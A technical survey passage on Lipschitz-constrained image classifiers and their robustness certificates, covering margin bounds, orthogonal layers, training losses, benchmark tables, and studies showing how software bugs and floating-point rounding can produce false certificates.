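Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores for an image $x$, and let $L$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $F$ in Euclidean distance. Let $y$ be the class with the highest score and $j$ any other class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by a vector $d = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$, whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$.

The lead of $y$ over $j$ changes by $d_y - d_j$. For a vector $d$ of a given length, the lead shrinks most if the score of $y$ falls and the score of $j$ rises by the same amount, $\|d\|_2/\sqrt2$ each. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,\|d\|_2$, and

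$$F_y(x+\delta) - F_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; F_y(x) - F_j(x) - \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side stays positive for every $j$, so the prediction stays the same, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this result to certify networks. The numerator is the margin if the network classifies the image correctly. If it doesn't, the result only guarantees that the prediction stays wrong. Certified accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is therefore the share of test images with a margin above $\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.141, so a network with $L = 1$ needs a margin of 0.20.

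Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a bound that is often tighter. If the last layer is fully connected, with one row of weights $w_i$ per class, and $L_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the network before it, then $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_y - w_j\|_2$ can replace $\sqrt2\,L$ for each pair of classes. Suppose the rows for two classes are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The last layer has spectral norm 1.26, so the general formula divides the margin by $1.79\,L_{\text{sub}}$. The difference of the rows has length 0.89, so the tighter formula divides it by $0.89\,L_{\text{sub}}$ and certifies twice the radius. The general formula underestimates the radius here because the direction that this layer stretches most changes both scores equally and leaves the margin unchanged.

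The same reasoning works for networks with many outputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) applies it to networks that assign a class to every pixel. Each pixel has its own certified radius, but an attacker has to divide the effect of one perturbation of size $\epsilon$ among all the pixels. The squared radii of the pixels whose predicted class changes can therefore add up to at most $\epsilon^2$. If every pixel has a radius of 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.3 can change the predicted class of at most nine pixels.

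### What an ordinary network gets

For the earlier example of 20 layers with spectral norm 2.5 each, $L$ is about 91 million, so even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only about 0.00000008. Changing a single colour value by one step of 1/255 moves the image about 50,000 times as far. The certificate is correct, but it covers no other image with ordinary 8-bit colour values.

A better estimate of $L$ would help only to a degree, because ordinary networks are in fact sensitive to small changes in the input. Brau and colleagues measured how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 image. In a ResNet-56, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for this image could exceed that distance. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image. Its margin can't fall faster than 1.41 per unit of distance, while the ResNet's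 fell at an average rate of about 146.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step of the reasoning contributes to the shortfall in a small, ordinarily trained convolutional network. The product bound was 39.9 times the largest sensitivity they found anywhere. That sensitivity was 1.13 times the local sensitivity near the images, and an attack had to go 1.82 times as far as the local sensitivity implied. Together these factors make the certified radius about 82 times smaller than the perturbation the attack needed. The split is approximate because the searches may have missed points where the network is more sensitive, but most of the shortfall came from multiplying the layer norms.

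### Why a cap on the largest singular value is not enough

Dividing every layer by its spectral norm reduces the bound, which is the product of the norms, to 1, but can leave it as loose as before. Dividing the two-pixel matrix from the earlier examples by 3 leaves singular values of 1 and 1/3. A difference between two inputs keeps its full length only if it points in the direction with singular value 1. If it meets each layer at a random angle, it keeps about three quarters of its length per layer and about 0.3% after 20 layers. The margins shrink with it, but the certificate still divides them by 1.

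Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, describe the problem in terms of gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to the input passes back through every layer, and no layer of norm 1 can lengthen it, so if one layer shortens it, no other layer can make up for the loss. A score can therefore change at the full rate the certificate allows only if every layer preserves the gradient's length.

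The ReLU doesn't do this, because it sets the gradient to zero wherever its input is negative. Anil and colleagues prove that a network with layers of norm at most 1 and activations like the ReLU must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. With these layers and activations, a network can't even compute the absolute value of a number. The usual formula, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, takes two layers of norm $\sqrt2$. Scaling both layers to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$, which halves every margin and certified radius. They also found that when ReLU networks were trained under such constraints, most activations stayed positive, which preserves the gradient but makes the network nearly linear.

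Their alternative, GroupSort, divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin. If the larger number goes first, MaxMin turns (3, 1, −2, 5) into (3, 1, 5, −2). For any given input, sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. Sorting is still not linear, because the rearrangement depends on the input. A network with MaxMin can compute the absolute value using only layers of norm 1. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, MaxMin sorts the pair, and the second layer divides both numbers by $\sqrt2$ and subtracts the smaller from the larger.

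The linear layers also have to preserve the gradient, which is why the orthogonal convolutions described earlier are useful. Anil and colleagues prove that this requirement need not restrict what a network can compute. If a network with layers of norm at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function.

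Suppose a network uses only orthogonal layers and GroupSort, and no layer is wider than the one before it. Then the gradient of a single output score has length 1 almost everywhere, so the product bound on that score's Lipschitz constant is exact. The certified radius can still be smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, because the direction of steepest change may turn on the path to that input.

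Training also seems to favour orthogonal layers when the construction only requires a norm of at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that several such layers, including the almost-orthogonal rescaling described earlier, are nearly orthogonal after training, even if they don't start that way.

Preserving length severely restricts small kernels. Hu and colleagues prove that when the kernel is small compared with the image, a single-channel convolution with wrap-around padding preserves all distances only if the kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a layer only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign, so an orthogonal convolution with a small kernel has to combine several channels to do more. Larger kernels can have more nonzero weights, as in the earlier Cayley example, which produced an orthogonal filter with four nonzero weights on a signal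 of length four.

A skip connection can also solve the ReLU's problem. One of the layers that Brau and colleagues list has the form

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x + b).$$

For a single number with $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$, this is $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $-|x|$ and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The general rule for skip connections would give a bound of 3, but this layer never increases distances because of how the branch is subtracted from the input. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Anil and colleagues have a similar result for GroupSort. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with more than two classes need.

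### Training for large margins

A network with $L = 1$ can still have margins close to zero, which make its certificates useless. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, does little to prevent this. Suppose the correct class leads nine others by 0.20, just enough to certify the standard radius on CIFAR-10. The loss converts the scores to probabilities, and the correct class gets only 12%, compared with 10% if all ten scores were equal. The loss is therefore almost the same for an image with a useful certificate as for one with none. A 1-Lipschitz network can't raise the probability by enlarging its scores, as an ordinary network would.

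Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, builds the required margin into the loss. Before computing the loss, it adds $\sqrt2\,L\,c$ to every score except that of the correct class, where $c$ is the radius the user wants to guarantee. With $L = 1$ and $c = 0.141$, it adds 0.20. An image that scores 0.5 for the correct class and 0.4 for the runner-up then counts as an error, because the runner-up's score rises to 0.6.

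Their method estimates $L$ at every training step rather than requiring the network to be 1-Lipschitz. The estimate uses one round of power iteration per layer, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. Training can then reduce the loss by lowering $L$ as well as by raising the margins. The estimate includes the batch normalisation multipliers, so training can't lower it merely by moving scale from the convolutions to those multipliers. If $c$ is very large, the network does best by giving every image the same scores, so the user has to trade the radius against accuracy.

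Later losses for 1-Lipschitz networks combine this offset with a temperature $t$. Brau and colleagues' version subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct score, divides all the scores by $t$, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by $t$. Setting $m = \sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$ has the same effect as adding that amount to all the other scores.

The temperature determines how far beyond the offset a larger margin continues to lower the loss. In the ten-class example without an offset, a temperature of 0.05 raises the probability of the correct class from 12% to 86%, so a larger margin can lower the loss only a little further. At a higher temperature, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Consistent with this, Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower accuracy on unaltered images.

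*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo, which adds an extra class for predictions that cannot be certified. The extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$, or a tighter value that depends on the pair of classes. If the two highest ordinary scores are 0.9 and 0.6 and $L = 1$, the extra class scores 0.80 at a radius of 0.141 and 1.02 at a radius of 0.3. The prediction is certified at the smaller radius but not at the larger one, where the extra class has the highest score. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one, which penalises predictions that are wrong or uncertified.

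The margin available to all these losses is limited. If two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart, the prediction has to change somewhere between them, so their certified radii can't add up to more than $D$. Some recent losses therefore avoid enlarging margins where it isn't needed. For example, EMMA adjusts the offset to the runner-up class of each image, and logit annealing reduces the incentive to enlarge margins that are already well above the target.

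### How a certificate can be false

The proof holds only if $L$ is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant, and neither the norms of the reshaped kernels nor power iteration guarantees this. Small underestimates compound across layers, so if each of 20 layers has a true norm 1% above its estimate, the certified radius is 22% too large.

Programming errors can do far more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the published GloRo software:

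- To avoid dividing by zero, its power iteration adds $10^{-9}$ to the length of the vector before rescaling it. For a layer with very small weights, this makes the vector shrink in every round, and the estimated norm comes out too low.
- If all the scores are equal, the program certifies the prediction at any radius, although the smallest change could decide the winner. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such scores.
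- For even smaller weights, rounding makes the computed Lipschitz constant zero, so the program certifies every prediction.

To demonstrate the error in power iteration, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary, unprotected network on MNIST. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network's predictions and true sensitivity stayed essentially the same. The GloRo software nevertheless reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the software had certified all 8,682 as robust.

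The remedy was a new certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose software checks proofs that a program meets its specification. The certifier calculates the norms by Gram iteration, which approaches them from above, and uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. When it shortens long fractions to save time, it adds a bound on the resulting error. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms, and the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

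This rigour lowered certified accuracy only slightly. For networks trained with GloRo in the normal way, the new certifier's figures were 0.01 percentage points below the original software's on MNIST and 0.22 points below on CIFAR-10. But computing the norms took about 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one.

On MNIST, the certificates were also close to the best possible. At a radius of 0.3, the share of certified predictions was 1.72 percentage points below the share that withstood several attacks. The gap was larger for the CIFAR-10 network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that 46.1% of that network's predictions were certified at a radius of 0.141 and that attacks changed at least 33.4%, which leaves about a fifth neither certified nor changed by an attack.

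Even a verified certifier can issue false certificates, because it is proved correct for a network that calculates with exact numbers. Real networks round after every operation, so two inputs can produce scores a fixed distance apart however close the inputs are, and no Lipschitz constant bounds such jumps. Murray found false certificates for the three image networks that Tobler and colleagues had tested, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii.

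An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate certificates. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output biases to cancel it. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding errors became large compared with the margins. The network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the verified method still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10.

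Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius and requiring that much extra margin. The resulting certifier rejected all the known false certificates. It also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error, which cut the calculation for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds. Murray checked the theory by machine, but not the Python program that implements it.

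The extra margin reduced the share of certified predictions by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of the six networks tested, but on CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring the network's behaviour in higher precision before deployment raised it to 33.0%. Murray attributes the loss on CIFAR-10 to the length of the inputs relative to the certified radius. The possible rounding error grows with input length, while the margin needed for the certificate grows with the radius, and the ratio of length to radius was 207 on CIFAR-10 but only 35 on handwritten characters. A network of the same design lost only 1.2 points on the characters, so network size doesn't explain the loss.

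## How accurate are networks built to be 1-Lipschitz, and what do they give up?

The best 1-Lipschitz networks could certify about 63% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 in 2021, and about 82% by 2026. Most of this gain came from larger networks, better training and artificially generated training images, with relatively little from new ways of making a layer orthogonal.

Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. In experiments by Senderovich and colleagues, an ordinary wide residual network with 17 million weights classified 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The best 1-Lipschitz network trained on the same dataset has 256 million weights and reaches 85.0%.

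### Certified accuracy since 2021

Li and colleagues introduced certified accuracy at 36/255 as a measure in 2019, together with block-orthogonal convolutions, and later work kept the radius. The table gives results that Hu and colleagues collected when they presented LipNeXt. Some of its entries need a word of explanation:

- LOT makes a free matrix $\theta$ orthogonal by multiplying it by $(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$.
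- CPL is the ReLU layer with a built-in skip connection from the previous section, and SLL is the same layer with almost-orthogonal rescaling (AOL) in place of the division by the norm.
- LiResNet has no built-in limit of 1. It estimates its Lipschitz constant by power iteration and penalises it in the loss.

"Generated" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model, which learns to produce new images resembling those in a dataset. All accuracies are percentages.

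| Year | Network | Weights (millions) | Generated | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21 | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| 2021 | Skew-orthogonal (SOC), 20 layers | 27 | No | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| 2022 | LOT, 20 layers | 18 | No | 77.1 | 64.3 | 36.3 |
| 2022 | CPL | 236 | No | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
| 2022 | AOL | 136 | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
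| 2023 | SLL | 236 | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| 2025 | BRONet (block reflectors) | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| 2025 | Block reflectors | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

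Hu and colleagues write that the smaller LipNeXt beats earlier networks of similar size by clear margins. It leads BRONet by 3.4 points at 108/255, but by 0.6 points at 36/255. The smaller lead is about 60 test images, little more than the standard error from the choice of test images.

The type of layer matters less than it appears to in the table, because each new layer usually came with a new architecture. In results with generated data, seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, in networks of 59 to 83 million weights, scored between 76.4% (LOT) and 78.3% (block reflectors) at 36/255. Cayley layers reached 77.7% and skew-orthogonal layers 78.2%, each about 16 points above their 2021 results with the same method of making the layers orthogonal.

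On ImageNet, certified accuracy at the same radius is about half as high.

| Network | Weights | Generated | Clean | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

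The largest LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many weights as BRONet but certifies only half a percentage point more than BRONet with generated images. An ordinary ResNet-34, with about 22 million weights, reached 73.4% clean accuracy in Grishina and colleagues' experiments. The guarantee is also weaker in practice than on CIFAR-10, because at the common image size of 224×224 pixels, a perturbation of Euclidean size 36/255 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one 8-bit step.

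### Block reflectors and LipNeXt

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the block reflector formula from the earlier table to an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ with more rows than columns. The resulting matrix $W$ reverses every direction that the columns of $\theta$ span and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged, so it preserves all lengths. If $\theta$ is the single column (1, 1), the rows of $W$ are (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and $W$ turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3). $\theta$ needs fewer columns than rows because a square $\theta$ of full rank would always give $-I$, and training could not change it. Having fewer columns also saves time. If $\theta$ has a quarter as many columns as rows, inverting $\theta^\top\theta$ takes about a sixty-fourth of the work of inverting a full-sized matrix.

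A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal map. For example, it cannot rotate a plane by 90 degrees, but two reflections in a row can.

Lai and colleagues prefer an exact formula because iterative methods can leave a layer that isn't 1-Lipschitz. Skew-orthogonal layers truncate an infinite series, and LOT approximates a matrix square root by Newton's method. When Lai and colleagues gave LOT a standard random initialisation instead of the identity, the layer was not orthogonal, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Their own layer pads the image with zeros and then removes the padding. This slightly lowers the signal's norm but cannot invalidate a robustness certificate.

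LipNeXt has no convolution kernels to make orthogonal. Each block works as follows:

1. It adds a learned pattern to the image, which marks the position of each pixel. The pattern is the same for all images, so it doesn't change the distance between two of them.
2. It multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix $R$.
3. It moves some of the channels one pixel up, down, left or right, with wrap-around, and leaves the rest in place.
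4. It multiplies by $R^\top$ and then by another orthogonal matrix $M$, and adds a bias.
5. It takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels.

The last step can replace MaxMin, the sorting of pairs described earlier. For example, rotating the pair (3, 5) by 45 degrees gives the sum and the difference, (8, −2), both divided by $\sqrt2$. Taking the absolute value of the second number and rotating back gives (5, 3), the sorted pair.

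Hu and colleagues first found that zero padding worked better than wrap-around padding, although it loses whatever moves past the edge. They suspected that the zeros helped by marking where the edges were. Adding the position pattern and going back to wrap-around padding gave better results than zero padding, which supports this explanation.

The optimiser keeps $R$ and $M$ orthogonal by multiplying them by $\exp(\Delta)$ at each step, where $\Delta$ is a small skew-symmetric matrix. Large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms of the series for $\exp(\Delta)$ are usually enough. When $\Delta$ has a Frobenius norm of 0.05, keeping the terms up to $\Delta^2$ stretches a two-dimensional rotation by about two parts in ten million. Over 100,000 such steps the error could add up to 2%, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

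LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can be off by up to 0.4% in each number it stores. Brau and colleagues point out that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training and certification. Murray's false certificates, which came from 32-bit rounding, show that this is a practical concern.

These networks also do not use attention, the main component of transformers. An attention layer averages its inputs with weights that it computes from the same inputs, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the inputs and no single Lipschitz constant holds for all of them. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

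### Comparing layers at equal cost

Published accuracies are hard to compare because the architectures differ. For example, *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, compares CPL with new training runs of skew-orthogonal and Cayley networks, but the layers were too different to use in the same architecture. It repeats the published figures for an improved skew-orthogonal network, whose code was not yet public.

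In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) therefore compare the layers on memory, speed and certified accuracy. They do not rank the layers overall, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the radius to certify. Brau and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that the built-in skip connection of CPL and SLL improves performance.

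*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) statistically compared six types of layer and also found no overall advantage for strict orthogonality. The degrees of freedom of its test imply 121 test cases. Orthogonal layers ranked in the middle, averaging 3.4 for clean accuracy and 3.3 for certified accuracy at 36/255. They did significantly better than two of the other types and significantly worse than two. For clean accuracy, the Sandwich layer, which builds the activation into a 1-Lipschitz layer, had an average rank of 2.0 and significantly beat all five others.

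The layers differ more clearly in speed. Layers that work at each frequency need complex numbers, which standard software supports poorly at low precision. On eight H100 graphics processors, an ImageNet epoch took 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million weights and 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion. Libraries such as *Orthogonium* (2025), which offers many of these layers through one interface, should make such comparisons easier.

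At test time, by contrast, certification takes very little computation. The segmentation networks of Massena and colleagues certify a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in less than a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and certifies the majority vote with high probability.

### Higher accuracy from looser orthogonality

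Senderovich and colleagues raised both clean and certified accuracy by relaxing the constraint slightly. They replaced each convolution in LipConvNet, a plain chain of skew-orthogonal convolutions, with the compressed, three-part form described earlier. Here a penalty pushes the two outer 1-by-1 convolutions towards orthogonality but doesn't enforce it. The table compares the original network with the version that has 256 channels in the middle.

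| Layers | Clean, original | Clean, modified | Certified at 36/255, original | Certified at 36/255, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.6% | 78.3% | 59.1% | 65.4% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 78.4% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| 30 | 76.3% | 77.9% | 61.9% | 64.8% |

The reported variation between runs is mostly 0.1 to 0.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With five layers, the modified network even has slightly fewer weights than the original.

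The gain disappears as the penalty gets stronger. With five layers, increasing the penalty tenfold lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 75.7%, about the level of the original network. Senderovich and colleagues also attacked every test image and measured how much the scores changed per unit of change in the input. The largest ratio was 0.93 with the weak penalty and 0.58 with the strong one.

If the true Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the gain is legitimate. The original network used little more than half of the sensitivity its certificate allowed, and the modified one uses more of it to separate the classes. Senderovich and colleagues note, however, that a weaker penalty can produce networks with constants above 1 and better metrics. They selected networks whose measured ratio stayed below 1, but a ratio measured by attack is only a lower bound on the constant, so the true constant could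 still exceed 1.

A Lipschitz constant above 1 makes the certificates overstate robustness. If the ten outer convolutions of the five-layer network each had norm 1.02, the margin required at radius 36/255 would rise from 0.20 to 0.24, and images with margins between those values would count as certified without proof. In the 30-layer network, 60 such convolutions would raise the required margin to 0.65.

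This is easy to repair, because the norm of a 1-by-1 convolution is just the norm of a small matrix. Users can compute all these norms after training and divide the margins by their product. The modified networks' certified accuracies would be reliable only after this correction and an allowance for the error from truncating the series in the skew-orthogonal layers.

### What a Lipschitz constant of 1 rules out

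In principle, a 1-Lipschitz function can make the same predictions as any ordinary network with a finite Lipschitz constant, because dividing all the network's scores by that constant leaves its predictions unchanged. Béthune and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can have decision boundaries as complicated as those of any other network, and that the loss determines the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. However, the division shrinks the margins, so a classifier may keep its accuracy but lose nearly all its certificates.

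Useful certificates require scores that can change at the full permitted rate. As described earlier, networks that sort their activations allow this, unlike chains of ReLU layers. Anil and colleagues prove that sorting networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function $f$ with a single output. Their proof relies on the networks being able to match $f$ at any two chosen points, and on the maximum or minimum of two such networks being another one.

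The argument starts with a point $x$ and, for every other point $y$, a network that equals $f$ at both $x$ and $y$. Near $y$, this network is below $f + \varepsilon$. On a closed and bounded set, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the set, so the minimum of the corresponding networks is below $f + \varepsilon$ everywhere and still equals $f$ at $x$. Repeating this for finitely many points $x$ and taking the maximum of the resulting networks gives a network within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere.

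Brau and colleagues caution that this proof uses the maximum norm and doesn't directly apply to Euclidean distance. One difficulty is that computing the maximum of two networks requires feeding the input to both, and copying $x$ to $(x, x)$ leaves the maximum norm unchanged but multiplies Euclidean distances by $\sqrt2$.

Neither this theorem nor the earlier one for residual networks, by Murari and colleagues (2025), limits the size of the network, and size may be the harder constraint. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke consider $N$ training points in $d$ dimensions with noisy labels. They prove, under assumptions on the data and the weights, that any model with $p$ parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

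$$\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}} .$$

Fitting the labels takes roughly $N$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many. For CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is about 154 million, and the LipNeXt networks trained on it have between 64 and 512 million weights. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, $Nd$ is about 190 billion, nearly 100 times the size of the largest LipNeXt. The comparison is rough, because the law leaves out constant factors and real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The law also concerns networks that fit the training labels closely, which the ImageNet networks are unlikely to do.

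### Where the remaining gap comes from

A lack of training images can't explain the whole loss of clean accuracy, since an ordinary network reaches 95.5% on CIFAR-10 without generated data. Training for large margins causes part of the loss. When Hu and colleagues trained a billion-weight LipNeXt on ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 55.9% with training for a radius of 36/255 and 40.2% with training for a radius of 1. The latter network certified 21.1% of the images at radius 1. The architecture and the constraint were the same, so the 16-point difference comes from the training settings, as Béthune and colleagues would predict.

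The CIFAR-10 results show a similar trade-off. CPL and AOL certify almost the same share of images at 36/255, but AOL is 7 points less accurate on clean images and certifies 16 points more at 108/255. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) trained AOL with a loss whose temperature favours large margins. CPL and AOL also use different layers, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

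Several researchers also blame limited capacity. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), Prach and Lampert observe that fitting the training data generally seems harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalising from it. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) say in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the best Lipschitz-based methods tend to underfit. Lai and colleagues support this with a theorem that the lowest achievable margin-based loss is higher for a less flexible set of networks. They conclude that a network can't give every image a large margin, which motivates their logit annealing loss.

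LipNeXt's scaling experiments fit this explanation. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, certified accuracy rose steadily with width:

| Width (32 blocks) | Clean | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

The network in each row has about twice as many weights as the one before, and its certified accuracy is 1.6 to 2.0 points higher, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 blocks added 0.7 points, and going from 64 to 128 added nothing. If each doubling of the weights added 1.8 points, raising certified accuracy from 30% to 60% through width alone would take a network about 100,000 times as large.

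On CIFAR-10, larger networks soon need more training data to keep improving. Without generated images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Adding generated images to the larger network's training raised accuracy at these radii by 6.0 and 11.6 points, respectively. Doubling the network again then improved accuracy at every radius, including by 2.5 points at 36/255. The law of Bubeck and Sellke suggests a similar link between data and size, because fitting more training points equally smoothly requires more parameters.

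Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data on CIFAR-10 in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). Brau and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of about 5 points of certified accuracy each time the training set doubles. At that rate, tripling the original training set would add about as much as the 7.7 points that block reflector networks gained from generated images at 36/255. Brau and colleagues doubt that data can be scaled up indefinitely.

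## Does controlling singular values protect an ordinary network from attack?

The networks in the previous section need special layers for their guarantees, and they lose accuracy on unaltered images. Controlling the singular values of an ordinary network's convolutions requires no special layers, but in experiments it made some networks slightly more robust and others less robust, even when the perturbations were very small. Adversarial training protects ordinary networks much better, and controlling singular values seems to help most when combined with it.

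### The size of an attack

Singular values limit Euclidean distances, but most attacks on ordinary networks limit the largest change to any single number in the image. If an image consists of $d$ numbers, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4. An attack at 8/255, the most common size, can therefore reach a Euclidean length of 1.74, as given earlier. Attacks at 4/255 and 1/255 can reach 0.87 and 0.22.

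How much the extra length helps the attack depends on the gradient $g$ of the margin. If the margin is roughly linear near an image, a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can lower it by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. A perturbation that changes each number by at most $\epsilon$ can lower it by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The two reductions are equal if the gradient is concentrated on a single number. The second is 55 times as large if the gradient is spread evenly over the image, and about 44 times as large if its entries look like Gaussian noise. Controlling singular values can limit $\|g\|_2$ but not how widely the gradient is spread.

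Liang and Huang's test of a 1-Lipschitz network illustrates the difference. They took the published weights of the network that Li and colleagues had built from block-orthogonal convolutions, and ran AutoAttack on it, a standard set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. AutoAttack needs no tuning for each network, and it counts an image as robust only if all the attacks fail. When the attacks could change each number in an image by up to 8/255, the network classified 8.4% of the images correctly, compared with 72.2% without an attack. This doesn't contradict the network's certificates, which cover perturbations about a twelfth as long.

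### Parseval networks

Cisse and colleagues tested their Parseval networks in 2017 with the fast gradient sign method. In a single step, this attack changes every number in the image by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. They gave the perturbation's size as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 40 decibels, the perturbation's Euclidean norm is 1% of the image's. For a uniform mid-grey image, that changes each number by about 1.3/255.

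Liang and Huang interpret the published results as showing a slight improvement in robustness in most cases and a loss in some. The improvements are upper estimates because the experiments used a single-step attack, which misses many adversarial examples that an attack with more steps would find. The method controlled the singular values of the reshaped kernels, so the experiments provide little evidence about the spectral norms of the convolutions themselves.

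### Clipping four architectures

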